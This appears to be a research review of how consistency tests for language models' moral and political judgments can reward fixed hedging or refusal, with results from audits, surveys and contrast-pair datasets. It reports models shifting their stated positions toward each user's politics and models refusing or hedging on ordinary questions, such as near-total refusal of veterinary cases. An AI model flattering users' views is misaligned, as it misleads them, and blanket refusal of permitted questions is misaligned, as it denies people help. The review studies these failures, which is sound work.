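In the minority of replies where they took a position, several systems in the audit expressed the user's view rather than a stable view of their own.

DeepSeek took a position in about a quarter of its replies on abortion. On a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), those positions averaged 0.1 for strongly conservative users and about 8 for those at the liberal end. Whether abortion should be legal does not depend on who is asking, so an invariant answer would not change with the user's politics.

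DeepSeek had also taken sides before users asked the direct questions. In their opening messages, users made four statements about their own views, and an exploratory part of the audit scored the replies on the same scale. By the last statement, DeepSeek's replies averaged 2.9 for strongly conservative users and 6.9 for strongly liberal ones. It then declined most of the direct questions, so a test that scored only its responses to those would have made it look cautious.

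Pressure had a similar effect on Grok 3, an earlier release Timoneda tested with the same script in February 2026. It took a position in at most 8% of its replies to the question and to the first request for a direct answer. After the second request, it answered 56% of strongly liberal users and 68% of moderately liberal ones. Its positions averaged 9.2 for strong liberals and 1.9 for moderate conservatives. Five months later, Grok 4.3 still moved towards conservatives but no longer towards liberals. If every refusal is scored as 5, the middle of the scale, the two releases average 5.10 and 4.72, and the change between them almost disappears.

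These results include only the replies that gave a position, and those may not be typical. DeepSeek's apparent deference to the user could disappear or even reverse if the positions it withheld were opposite to the ones it gave. Timoneda calculated that worst case and could not rule it out for DeepSeek on abortion. The pattern holds under a milder assumption about which users get answers. Withheld positions are not a concern for GPT-5.5, because it answered nearly everyone. It also moved towards the user, giving strong liberals an average of 8.4 and strong conservatives 4.8.

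These results differ from those of Llama-3.1-405B, whose choices in the dilemmas followed an order of values that it had also stated in general terms. A hedged answer alone therefore doesn't tell us whether a model has a set of priorities or hardly any.

### The answer most people give

A survey question with fixed options leaves a model less room to hedge. The usual suspicion with such questions is that the model gives the majority's answer and drops everyone else's. Researchers can check this against the spread of answers within a group of people.

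*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* uses three large opinion surveys: the General Social Survey, the American National Election Studies and the World Values Survey. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked for one answer. The researchers calculated the chance that two answers from the model would match, then divided it by the chance that two people from the group gave the same answer. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers vary as much as the group's, and a higher ratio means they vary less.

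Suppose 70% of a group agrees with a statement and 30% disagrees. Two people picked at random give the same answer with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. A model that always agrees with the statement gives the same answer every time, so the ratio of its consistency to the group's is 1/0.58, or about 1.7.

Three of the four small models tested had median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92, so they were clearly too uniform. All three were worst on the World Values Survey, the only one of the three surveys that covers many countries. The fourth model, Qwen3.5-2B, started close to 1 on every survey.

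The ratio shows that a model repeats itself, but a model that always gave the least popular answer would get the same score as one that always gave the most popular. The distance between the model's answers and the group's is more informative. Before fine-tuning, the median total variation distance (0 is a perfect match) was between 0.32 and 0.76, depending on the model and survey. A model that always gave the group's most popular answer would reach 0.76 only if fewer than a quarter of the group had chosen it. That can happen on a question with ten options but is unlikely on one with two or three, so at the upper end of the range some of the repeated answers were probably not the popular ones.

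The researchers then trained each model on real responses, counting one person's answer to one question as one example. A small amount of this training could make the results worse. Qwen3.5-2B's ratio started near 1 and rose as high as 2.22 before it recovered. Beyond about 3,000 examples, the median ratio was within 10% of the human level for all four models on all three surveys. The improvement also held when the researchers compared the models with people whose answers they had not used in training.

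So these models can express a wider range of answers than their narrow responses suggest. The study does not establish where the narrowness came from, because it started from released chat models that had already gone through instruction training.

*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of making one small model, Phi-3-mini, represent ten demographic groups, drawing 500 answers to each of 193 World Values Survey questions. One was a persona prompt, such as an instruction to answer as a person born and raised in Germany. The other was fine-tuning versions of the model on Reddit discussions from forums for each group.

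With persona prompting, the model more often gave the same answer to a question in every sample. Its answers varied less than they did without a persona, although they moved closer to the group's for every group except liberals. Williams and colleagues describe this as a collapse towards one stereotyped response. The fine-tuned versions often had the opposite problem and showed more disagreement than the real group.

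The fine-tuned versions gave more varied answers than persona prompting but were slightly worse at reproducing how opinions are related. In real surveys, groups that score high on one question tend to score high on certain others. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with those links, persona prompting scored 0.158 and the fine-tuned versions 0.090. Both were far below the 0.999 that two random halves of the real respondents scored against each other.

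A model that gives the popular answer to each question also differs from one that always hedges, because its answers change from question to question, so it would respond correctly to many contrast pairs. If most people would smuggle medicine for their own child but not for a stranger, a model that reports the popular view gives both verdicts without weighing anything. It would be detectable only where the popular answer differs from the one that the facts of the case support.

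### Defaults that depend on a cue

Some fallback answers appear only when the prompt contains a particular cue. A consistency test will miss them if all its prompt variants contain the cue, or if none does.

The language of the question can be such a cue. Timoneda cites a 2025 study by Urman and Makhortykh, who found that Google's consumer chatbot refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian and 19% in English. Rewording the questions within either language would probably not have revealed the difference.

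The user's politics can also affect whether a model takes a position. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position on abortion in 35% of its replies to strongly conservative users and in about 3% of its replies to everyone else. Gemma endorsed the scientific consensus on climate change in nearly all of its replies to users who accepted the evidence, but took a position in only a little more than half of its replies to users who had expressed doubts.

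Famous dilemmas may work in the same way. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Philosophers and journalists have discussed the case so often that a model could return the usual verdict whenever the trolley appears, however the question is worded. Posing the same choice in an unfamiliar setting, with the same numbers of lives at stake, would help show whether the verdict depends on the numbers or the story.

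A default can also be a rule of conduct, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's habit of disclosing the data policy in Libert and colleagues' simulation may be an example. A model following such a rule gives a firm answer, so a count of hedges and refusals would miss it.

### When a hedge is the right answer

Developers have reasons to want their models to hedge. Timoneda describes the choice as a trade-off between three drawbacks. A journalist can quote a direct answer on abortion as the company's position. A system that agrees with each user tells different people different things, which looks manipulative once someone notices. Declining avoids both problems but makes the system less useful.

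Another motive, besides protecting the company's reputation, is to avoid swaying users' politics. Experiments have found that conversations with AI systems can change people's policy views and which candidates they prefer. If a system with hundreds of millions of users leaned one way, it could influence many of them. The public also disagrees about abortion, so there is no single view for the system to adopt.

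The second defence is that the hedge may be true. Mahajan and colleagues had to discard neutral answers to build their rankings, but they still call "depends" a valid stance on complex moral scenarios.

Both defences are sound, but neither justifies hedging on everything. In its published rules for its models, the Model Spec, OpenAI tells them not to have an agenda, but the same section includes the heading "No topic is off limits". Anthropic's evaluation of political even-handedness measures refusal rates as well as balance. By these standards, a model should be able to discuss a contested question fairly rather than decline all discussion of it.

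If a hedge reflects real disagreement or missing facts, it should become rarer as the disagreement narrows or the facts become available. Most of the audited systems show this pattern when whole topics are compared. Five of the six declined at least three-quarters of the time on abortion, and four of those five almost never declined on climate change or Nazism. This counts against the idea that these systems have collapsed to a single evasive reply.

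Comparing topics is a coarse test, however, because a model could pass it by learning a list of sensitive subjects and hedging whenever one comes up. Comparing cases within a topic would reveal more. Far fewer people object to abortion when the pregnancy would otherwise kill the woman than object to abortion in general, so a model whose hedging tracks disagreement should hedge less about that case. The audit asked only about abortion in general. Claude did mention exceptions such as ectopic pregnancy and rape in its replies to strongly conservative users, so it could at least draw the distinction.

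A model's hedging should also stay the same when only the user changes. Claude's and Gemma's hedging changed, and neutrality does not explain why a climate sceptic should get an evasive answer more often than someone who already accepts the science.

The meaning of "contested" is less clear. DeepSeek usually declined to answer on abortion but answered most users on Catalan independence, which is also contested. The audit treats climate change as settled because the scientific evidence is strong, although many people still doubt it. A model that hedged according to public opinion would hedge on climate change in places where doubt is common, while one that followed the evidence would not. Anyone testing whether a model hedges in the right places has to choose between these two standards before looking at the answers.

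## How consistency scores reward a fixed answer

A consistency test only compares a model's answers to the same question, so a model that hedges on every moral question, or forbids every action it is asked about, gets the highest possible mark on the common scores.

### The common scores

Suppose a researcher asks a model N variants of one question, and n(y) of them receive the answer y. Most studies use one of these scores, or something close to it, and average it over all the questions.

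| Score | Formula for one question | Value for a constant answer |
|---|---|---|
| Modal share | max n(y) / N | 1 |
| Pairwise agreement | sum over y of n(y) × (n(y) − 1), divided by N × (N − 1) | 1 |
| Flip rate | comparisons in which the answer changes / all comparisons | 0 |
| Plurality share | max n(y) / K, over K runs of a single wording | 1 |

In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) use the modal share, the share of variants that receive the most common answer. If three of four wordings get "forbid" and one gets "permit", the modal share is 0.75.

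Pairwise agreement is the chance that two wordings of a question, picked at random, receive the same answer. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) uses it to measure how much a training method improves a model's consistency. If the answers to four wordings split three to one, three of the six possible pairs agree, so pairwise agreement is 0.5, while the modal share is 0.75.

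A flip rate depends on what the researcher compares. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) gives a model the original version of a clinical case repeatedly, takes the model's majority decision as the baseline, and counts how often paraphrases lead to a different decision. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* compares each model's verdicts with and without extended reasoning. The verdict changed on 1% of scenarios for the Claude and Gemini models, the most stable in the study, and on 9% for Qwen3.5-397B.

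The plurality share is the modal share, the fraction of answers that match the most common one, computed over repeated runs of the same prompt. It therefore measures how often the model repeats an answer to one prompt, not whether the answer stays the same when the question is framed differently. *LUMOS* (2026) uses eleven runs per question, one that takes the model's most probable output and ten sampled at random. *LUMOS* also notes that the formula does not depend on whether the answer is correct.

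### Four artificial responders

In a toy example that can be scored by hand, four responders each answer ten dilemmas, and each dilemma is worded four ways. The weigher permits the action in five dilemmas and forbids it in the other five, and its verdict on each dilemma is the same for all four wordings. The hedger always replies "it depends", and the rule-follower always forbids the action. The noisy weigher gives the same verdicts as the weigher, except that in four dilemmas it gives the opposite verdict for one wording.

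| Responder | Modal share | Pairwise agreement | Flip rate over all pairs of wordings | Answers that match the weigher's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weigher | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0% | 40 of 40 |
| Hedger | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0% | 0 of 40 |
| Rule-follower | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0% | 20 of 40 |
| Noisy weigher | 0.9 | 0.8 | 20% | 36 of 40 |

The noisy weigher gives the same answer all four times on six dilemmas and splits three to one on the other four. Its modal share is (6 × 1 + 4 × 0.75) / 10 = 0.9, and its pairwise agreement is (6 × 1 + 4 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.8. If the four answers to each dilemma came from four runs of one wording, the plurality share would also be 0.9.

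Its flip rate depends on the baseline. Suppose the researcher compares only the original wording with the other three, which makes 30 comparisons. If the deviant answers all fall on reworded versions, four comparisons change and the flip rate is 13%. If they all fall on the original wording, twelve change and the rate is 40%, though the responder is equally steady in both cases.

On every score, the hedger and the rule-follower, which ignore the dilemmas, tie with the weigher and beat the noisy weigher, which matches the weigher's verdict nine times in ten. The formulas cannot distinguish the weigher from the hedger or the rule-follower. Even if the weigher reversed every verdict, all its scores would still be perfect.

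The noisy weigher's modal share of 0.9 is also less impressive than it sounds, because even random answers produce a fairly high modal share. With two possible verdicts and four wordings, a responder that tossed a coin for every answer would average a modal share of 0.69 and a pairwise agreement of 0.5.

### Refusals, neutral options and averages

How researchers handle replies that contain no verdict can raise a score further. For example, a responder might forbid the action in one wording of each dilemma and decline to answer in the other three. If refusals count as answers, its modal share is 0.75. If researchers drop refusals, N falls from four to one and the modal share rises to 1, a perfect score.

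The formula in Kamal and colleagues' study has this property because N counts only the valid variants. This probably made little difference there, because the prompts required the models to pick one of the listed options. It would matter much more in a study with open-ended answers.

Counting refusals does not solve the problem, because a model that refuses every time gets a perfect consistency score. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused two veterinary questions in every trial, with both of the opposite phrasings tested. The researchers did not score refusals and removed both questions from their main set.

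A model's settings can affect which cases are excluded as refusals. With extended thinking off or set to low effort, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused between 471 and 479 of the 480 veterinary cases. With a manual thinking budget, it refused none. Removing refusals would therefore score the same model on different sets of questions under different settings.

The filter can also remove thoughtful replies. The study flagged 121 answers from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and in 118 of them the model had engaged with the question but declined to put a moral judgment on a numeric scale. Most of these concerned assisted suicide, where declining is reasonable.

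*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), which compares models' values with European survey answers, drops every question that at least one model refused. This excluded eight questions, mostly about more controversial topics or specific institutions. The rule makes the models comparable, but a consistency study that used it would lose the questions most likely to get a fallback answer.

Other studies drop only the neutral answers, as *Mind the Gap* did to build its rankings. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), which measures models' political stances through politicians' social media posts, excluded "neutral" and "not sure" answers to check an earlier result. Larger models were still no more consistent than smaller ones, except in the DeepSeek family. Running the analysis with and without neutral answers is more informative than doing only one, because it shows whether the result depends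 on them.

Merging neutral answers into one category can raise a responder's consistency score. Suppose a responder answers the four wordings of a dilemma with "it depends", "both sides deserve equal weight", "I can't decide" and "I'd rather not say". Its modal share is 0.25 if the researcher codes these as four different answers and 1.0 if the researcher codes them all as neutral. Merging is sensible here because none of the replies recommends an action, but it also gives an evasive responder the top score.

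The way replies are coded can also hide evasion. Timoneda notes that earlier audits recorded a refusal only when a model explicitly declined to answer, which models rarely do. Under that rule, a reply that sets out both sides of the abortion debate and endorses neither counts as an ordinary answer.

On a numeric scale, a stable average is also weak evidence of how a responder answers individual dilemmas. Suppose 0 means "forbid", 5 means "it depends" and 10 means "permit". The hedger averages 5 over the ten dilemmas. The weigher also averages 5, with five answers at 0 and five at 10. So does a responder that answers 0 or 10 to the same dilemma depending on the wording, if the two answers balance out.

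An answer in the middle also has less room to move. The hedger can shift by at most 5 points, while a firm responder at either end can shift by 10. If a leading question moves the firm responder halfway to the opposite end and the hedger halfway to either end, the firm responder moves 5 points and the hedger 2.5. Measuring stability by average movement would then make the hedger look half as suggestible, though the difference comes entirely from the scale.

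Majority voting removes some of the variation in a model's answers before they are compared. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* takes the majority verdict from three samples of each scenario in each mode. If a model forbids an action in 80% of runs under each of two wordings, single answers to the two wordings would agree 68% of the time, but majority votes of three would agree 81% of the time. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* excludes the least stable cases, those in which no decision won more than half of the repeated trials.

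### Which variants expose which fallback

A constant answer always passes a consistency check, but some fallback answers are constant in only one respect. A model that always picks the first option is constant in position, but its verdict changes when the researcher reorders the options. The table shows what happens to the verdict when the options are "yes" and "no", in that order, and the format also allows a hedge.

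| Fallback | Question reworded | Options reordered | "Is it wrong?" becomes "Is it acceptable?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It depends" | Same verdict | Same verdict | Same verdict |
| Always forbids | Same verdict | Same verdict | Same verdict |
| Always the first option | Same verdict | Verdict changes | Verdict changes |
| Always "yes" | Same verdict | Same verdict | Verdict changes |

Paraphrasing alone doesn't reveal any of these habits. Reordering the options reveals the position habit, and reversing the question reveals the "yes" habit. Changing the wording or format doesn't reveal the hedger or the rule-follower, because both choose an option by its meaning and choose the same one in every case.

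Kamal and colleagues measured how much the type of variant matters. They gave models from four families (Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen) three sets of objective questions and three sets of opinion questions, including the Political Compass Test and the World Values Survey. The models had to choose one labelled option, and the researchers switched off random sampling so that only the prompt could change an answer. For comparison, the last column of the table below gives the calculated score of a responder that always picks the first of four options, if each option comes first equally often.

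| Change to the prompt | Objective questions | Opinion questions | Locked to the first option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 | 1 |
| Logically equivalent instructions | 0.943 | 0.928 | 1 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 | 1 |
| Paraphrase | 0.938 | 0.888 | 1 |
| New option labels | 0.827 | 0.771 | 1 |
| Layout and format | 0.873 | 0.743 | 1 |
| Option order | 0.485 | 0.328 | 0.25 |
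| Average | 0.849 | 0.787 | 0.893 |

Across both kinds of question, the mean modal share was 0.913 under paraphrase and 0.407 under reordering, so researchers who tested only paraphrases would have called these models stable.

The average depends heavily on which tests are included. Without the option-order test, the score for opinion questions would rise from 0.787 to 0.863. The responder that always picks the first option without reading the question has a higher average than the real models on both kinds of question, because it fails only one test in seven. Kamal and colleagues recommend reporting each type of change separately.

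The option-order figures need some caution. A model's modal share is at least as high as the share of orderings in which it answers correctly, so a mean of 0.485 on objective questions implies that the models were wrong more than half the time. Many models from these families do much better on ARC, one of the three objective sets, which contains school science questions. The study names the models only by family, so weak versions could explain the result. Kamal and colleagues describe mapping new labels back to the original options. If they did not do the same for reordered options, the score would have compared letters, and a model that kept choosing the same content would have scored lower.

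The lower average on opinion questions isn't strong evidence against response collapse. A collapsed model should be very steady on opinions, but the forced choice made a model that would have said "it depends" to everything pick an option, and the order or layout may well decide which one.

Other fallbacks depend on who is telling the story. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* reports flip rates of 7–8% for surface edits, such as adding that a conversation took place over breakfast, 9–12% for edits that pushed towards a verdict, such as the narrator adding that most people thought they had overreacted, and 21–27% for shifts of perspective. The four models can therefore look steady under surface edits but be much less steady when the point of view changes. A model that always hedged would have a flip rate of 0% for all three kinds of edit.

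De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues' small model shows the same split between types of variant. Training more than halved its flips when the researchers reversed the options, but on a test that presents a conflict from each party's perspective, the model sided with whoever was speaking 44.0% of the time, compared with 45.3% before training. Answers could also become steadier without training. Putting a few arbitrary worked examples in the untrained model's prompt cut its flips under reordering to 4.3%, a bigger drop than training had produced, but the model still sided with the speaker 48.8% of the time.

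### Stable and wrong

On questions with known answers, researchers can check whether a steady model is also right. Hejabi and colleagues warn that high agreement may come from a collapsed model that gives one label to everything, so they also report F1, an accuracy measure that falls when a model misses cases of a label or applies it wrongly. (They chose raw agreement over Fleiss' kappa, which discounts chance agreement, because kappa can mislead when one answer dominates.)

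Their results for the small model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, before any extra training, show why the second number is needed. Pairwise agreement was 85% both on a test of whether one text implies another and on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Mean F1 was 77.9 on the first and 11.5 on the second. An F1 that low on a test with two labels suggests that the model almost never used one of them.

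*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar check on language models that act as judges. Each judge read a question and two answers, one with a planted error, and picked the better answer. The researchers then swapped the order of the answers and asked again. A judge counted as robust only if it picked the correct answer both times. The table compares this strict score with plain consistency, the share of pairs where the judge picked the same answer both times, right or wrong.

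| Judge | Consistent | Consistent and correct | Consistent but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.9% | 95.3% | 1.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93.7% | 90.6% | 3.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.7% | 88.0% | 5.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.5% | 86.5% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4o | 87.3% | 72.9% | 14.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.0% | 71.3% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 80.9% | 61.0% | 19.9% |

GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict in both orders 80.9% of the time, but about a quarter of those verdicts were wrong. Li and colleagues adopted the strict rule because a judge that is consistently wrong is no more useful than an inconsistent one.

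Plain consistency ranks the seven judges in almost the same order as the strict score, but it makes the weak judges look much closer to the strong ones. The best and worst judges are 16 points apart on consistency and 34 on the strict score.

Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on finance questions. They changed each question in ten ways, including paraphrasing it, translating it and reordering its options, and measured agreement with an entropy-based score between 0 and 1. When the score was below 0.8, 34% of the answers were wrong, compared with 6% at 0.8 or above, so consistency was evidence of correctness.

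Nearly 90% of all the results scored 0.8 or above for consistency, so this group still contained 60% of the errors. In 78% of these steady errors, the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant, and raising the threshold to a perfect score removed few of them. The two models shared about three and a half times as many steady errors as chance would predict, so comparing them helped less than it would if their mistakes were independent. One of the ten changes negated the question, which made a different answer correct. An unchanged answer is then a mistake, but an agreement score counts it as a success.

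Repeated runs can mislead in the same way. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o five times each to predict the emoji that went with a tweet. The plurality share, meaning the share of runs that gave the most common answer, exceeded accuracy by 0.53 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.39 for GPT-4o, whereas the two measures stayed close on maths problems. The researchers describe the models as confidently and consistently wrong. Some of the gap comes from how the measures are calculated, since the plurality share over five runs can't fall below 0.2 but accuracy can fall to zero. Choosing an emoji is also a matter of taste, so a wrong prediction is a weaker case of error than a wrong answer in a finance exam.

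Finance exams have answer keys, and Li and colleagues planted the errors that their judges had to find. The ten dilemmas have no agreed key, but suppose everyone accepted the weigher's verdicts as one. If a dilemma counted only when the verdict was right in all four wordings, the weigher would score ten out of ten, the noisy weigher six, the rule-follower five and the hedger none. The consistency scores put the last three in the opposite order.

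People disagree about which answers to moral and political questions are correct. A strict legalist who thought all ten actions wrong would give the rule-follower ten out of ten and the weigher five. Kamal and colleagues therefore check only whether the model keeps its own answer to an opinion question, not whether that answer is right, and the weigher, the hedger and the rule-follower all keep theirs.

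## Tests that change the moral facts as well as the wording

A researcher can distinguish a model that weighs the moral facts from one that always hedges without deciding the right verdict on any dilemma. The researcher only needs to know whether two versions of a dilemma deserve the same verdict. A paired design includes variants, which should leave the verdict unchanged, and contrast pairs, which should change it. The model that always hedges fails every contrast pair because it gives both versions the same answer.

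*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) makes the general case for tests of this kind. It distinguishes moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. A model that refuses to smuggle the medicine may only be repeating a learned response. A contrast pair can test whether the refusal rests on the ban, because if it does, the refusal should disappear when the ban is removed. The roadmap calls for both adversarial and confirmatory evaluations, partly because competence lets people predict how a model will behave in new cases. The University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the co-authors works, gives the allocation of organ transplants as an example of a task that should wait for evidence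 of competence.

Researchers test whether models' moral judgments are consistent more often than they test whether those judgments respond to the facts. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models. Of these, 28 assessed whether judgments stayed consistent across similar scenarios or repeated questions, and 23 assessed whether models could weigh the relevant facts of a case. At most a third of the papers could therefore have tested both.

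### How researchers build a contrast pair

A contrast pair is harder to write than a paraphrase because the edit has to change only one fact, and that fact has to bear on the verdict. The two texts should also be similar in length and tone, or the model may be reacting to differences in those instead.

Sauter and Schirmer started from 680 ambiguous dilemmas in MoralChoice, a 2023 collection based on ten moral rules such as "do not kill" and "do not break your promises". They kept the 544 in which annotators agreed that exactly one of the two actions broke the rule. GPT-4o then wrote up to three changed versions of each dilemma, with instructions to keep the actions, the number of people and the main outcomes the same. After a manual review, 302 dilemmas and 585 changed versions remained, and these make up the Contextual MoralChoice data set.

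The table shows the three kinds of change in one dilemma, where a gang is holding hostages and the only way to save them is to kill its leader.

| Change | Edit to the hostage dilemma | Versions in the data set |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist | Adds that the killing could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes | 269 |
| Emotional | Adds the hostages' screams and pleas on a recording | 138 |
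| Relational | Makes the hostages your own family | 178 |

Of the three kinds of edit, only the relational one clearly replaces one fact with another. Relational versions average 38 words, against 36 for the base dilemmas. The other two kinds add 10 to 12 words, and part of what they add is already implied, such as that kidnapped people are terrified. A critic could argue that the emotional edits belong in the other half of the design, among the changes a good judge should ignore. The same shift would then count as a framing effect instead of content sensitivity.

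Edits meant to be morally irrelevant need checking too. Kilov and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to add details to short moral cases without changing the morally relevant facts. They accepted an edit only if it lowered the ratio of moral to non-moral words, as measured by a dictionary of moral vocabulary. Two experts then read edited cases independently and, by the thirtieth case, agreed almost completely that the added details were irrelevant.

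One of their own examples contains a morally relevant change that such checks can miss. A woman called Anika wants her family to pay an agency to look after its ageing members, instead of dividing the work at a yearly family ritual. The edited version adds the sound of a ticking clock, which is irrelevant, but it also makes Anika a nurse. Some people would think that a nurse has a stronger duty to help with the care, and others that she already does her share at work. A dictionary check would not flag the change because the word "nurse" adds little moral vocabulary.

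### Irrelevant additions in MORPH-1K

MORPH-1K, the test that Kilov and colleagues built from these cases, covers the half of the design in which the model's answer should not change. Its 1,000 cases cross 50 combinations of moral concerns, such as harm, cheating and betrayal, with four settings: personal life, work, public institutions and dealings with outsiders. GPT-5.4 wrote 4,532 cases, and the researchers selected about five for each of the 200 pairings.

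The noise took five forms: a pleasant, neutral or unpleasant story before the case, an unrelated chat before it, or extra details inside it. Each of the eight models listed the morally relevant features three times per version, and the researchers merged the three lists. They then compared the merged lists from the clean and noisy versions using an embedding model, which represents the meaning of text as numbers. They scored each feature by its similarity to its closest match in the other list, then averaged the scores to measure how similar the two lists were.

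The floor in the table is the average similarity between a model's lists for 500 pairs of unrelated cases. The last column is the similarity between its lists for the clean and noisy versions of the same case, minus the floor.

| Model | Same case, clean and noisy | Unrelated cases (floor) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
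| GPT-5.4 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.17 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.16 |

Qwen 3.6 Plus matches Gemini and Grok on similarity under noise but has the smallest gap, because its lists for unrelated cases resemble each other more than any other model's do. Some of its apparent consistency therefore comes from writing similar lists for every case.

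The floor reveals a model that uses one template for every case, but not one that uses several, such as one stock list for family disputes and another for workplace fraud. That model's floor would stay low because its lists for unrelated cases would differ, and noise would not change either list. But it would give the same list for two family disputes that called for opposite verdicts.

Contrast pairs within MORPH-1K would test for this. Anika objects that the ritual often pressures the same women into unpaid work. If the edited version said that men did most of this work, a sensitive model should drop the point about unfairness to women. The averaged score might hardly change, though. If nine of ten features match at 0.9 and the tenth falls to 0.6, the average drops only from 0.90 to 0.87, so a researcher would have to check the one feature that should have changed.

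The study has no upper reference point either, because it does not report how similar two sets of lists are when a model reads the same clean case twice. If that figure is also about 0.85, the noise made no difference, but if it is 0.95, the noise had a real effect. The noise did significantly change the length of the lists in 34 of the 40 combinations of model and noise. Kilov and colleagues interpret this as a change in format, with the same content divided into more or fewer items, but they acknowledge that their measure may be too coarse to detect a moral change.

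They also ran Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, to confirm that the measure could detect failure. Several of its scores were at or below 0.61, but that is the average floor of the eight main models, so the comparison does not show whether the small model fell to its own floor.

Stable lists can also be incomplete. MINT Lab, a research group at the Australian National University, summarizes an earlier experiment by Kilov and colleagues in *Language Model Moral Competence*. Several models were worse than people at identifying relevant features once the researchers mixed them with irrelevant details. MORPH-1K measures whether a list stays the same, so it doesn't penalize a model for overlooking the same consideration in both versions.

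### Morally loaded changes in Contextual MoralChoice

Sauter and Schirmer tested the other half, in which the answer should move. Each of their 22 models answered every version of every dilemma 60 times, spread evenly over the question forms and option orders. They measured the effect of a change as

shift = P(rule-breaking action in the changed version) − P(rule-breaking action in the base version)

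If a model chooses to kill the gang's leader in 12 of 60 runs when the hostages are strangers and in 21 of 60 when they are family, the rate rises from 20% to 35%, a shift of 15 percentage points.

When a model gave no usable answer to a dilemma in one of the question forms, the researchers recorded 50% for that form. A model that refused every question would therefore have a shift of zero. This probably mattered little, because refusals and invalid answers made up less than 5% of responses for most models.

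In the base dilemmas, the median probability of breaking the rule was below 50% for 19 of the 22 models. The edits mostly shifted models 5 to 15 points towards breaking the rule. On average, the shifts were largest for the consequentialist edits and smallest for the relational ones.

The size of the shift depended on the rule. Among the 24 combinations of rule and change with at least five dilemmas, 21 had an average shift significantly above zero. The shift was 16 points for relational edits to dilemmas about depriving someone of pleasure, but less than half a point for consequentialist edits to dilemmas about cheating. A model that ignored the content and became more permissive whenever the text grew longer would not produce such uneven results, unless the longer edits happened to fall under the rules with larger shifts.

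The researchers also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas. Each person saw only one version of each, as the models did. In the base versions, people chose the rule-breaking action 57% of the time, more often than most models did. Relational edits raised that share by 12.2 points, emotional edits by 10.5 and consequentialist edits by 8.3, the reverse of the order for the models. The instructions told people to go with their gut feeling, which may explain part of these results. The sample was also mostly young and European.

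Models and people seldom responded most strongly to the same dilemmas. The study reports 66 rank correlations between the models' shifts and people's, three for each model. Sixty of them were below about 0.45, a level that chance alone can easily produce with only 20 dilemmas. GPT-5.1's three were all close to zero.

This half lacks a baseline of irrelevant edits. MORPH-1K can't provide one because the two studies have no models in common, and models make a choice in one study but write a list in the other. A full paired test would make both morally relevant and irrelevant edits to the same dilemmas and use the same models throughout.

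### Why newer closed models move less

Sauter and Schirmer found that sensitivity to the changes rose in newer open models, such as Llama and DeepSeek, and fell in newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The newer closed models also followed the rules more strictly to begin with. GPT-5.1 shifted by 5.3 points after consequentialist edits, 3.7 after emotional edits and 4.7 after relational edits, compared with averages of 10.1, 8.2 and 6.7 for the four OpenAI models.

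The fall could mean that these models hold their principles more firmly, or that they are moving towards a fixed answer, "obey the rule". Some of it may also come from measuring shifts in percentage points. Suppose a change in the facts doubles the odds that a model breaks the rule. If the model was undecided, the chance rises from 50% to 67%, a shift of 17 points. If it broke the rule only 10% of the time, the chance rises to 18%, and from 2% it rises to about 4%. The same change in odds therefore produces a smaller shift in a more decisive model, and newer closed models are more decisive.

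The evidence counts against complete collapse. OpenAI's models chose the rule-breaking action in 29% of their answers to the base dilemmas. GPT-5.1's probabilities of breaking the rule clustered near 0 and 1, whereas a model that always obeyed would have only the cluster near 0. As a group, the closed models shifted more than the open models after emotional edits (7.7 points against 5.8) and relational edits (6.3 against 4.8), and less only after consequentialist edits.

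Collapse that affects only certain kinds of dilemma is harder to rule out. In the 20 dilemmas with human answers, people became more willing to help someone die when the text emphasised the patient's agony, but most models' answers did not change. Models also hardly responded when a dilemma contained an explicit command, such as a military order to stand down while civilians were in danger. But some of the larger closed models completely reversed their choice about banning a controversial user from a social media platform when the text spelled out the harm. Sauter and Schirmer suspect that safety training and training to follow instructions explain the cases where models barely responded. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

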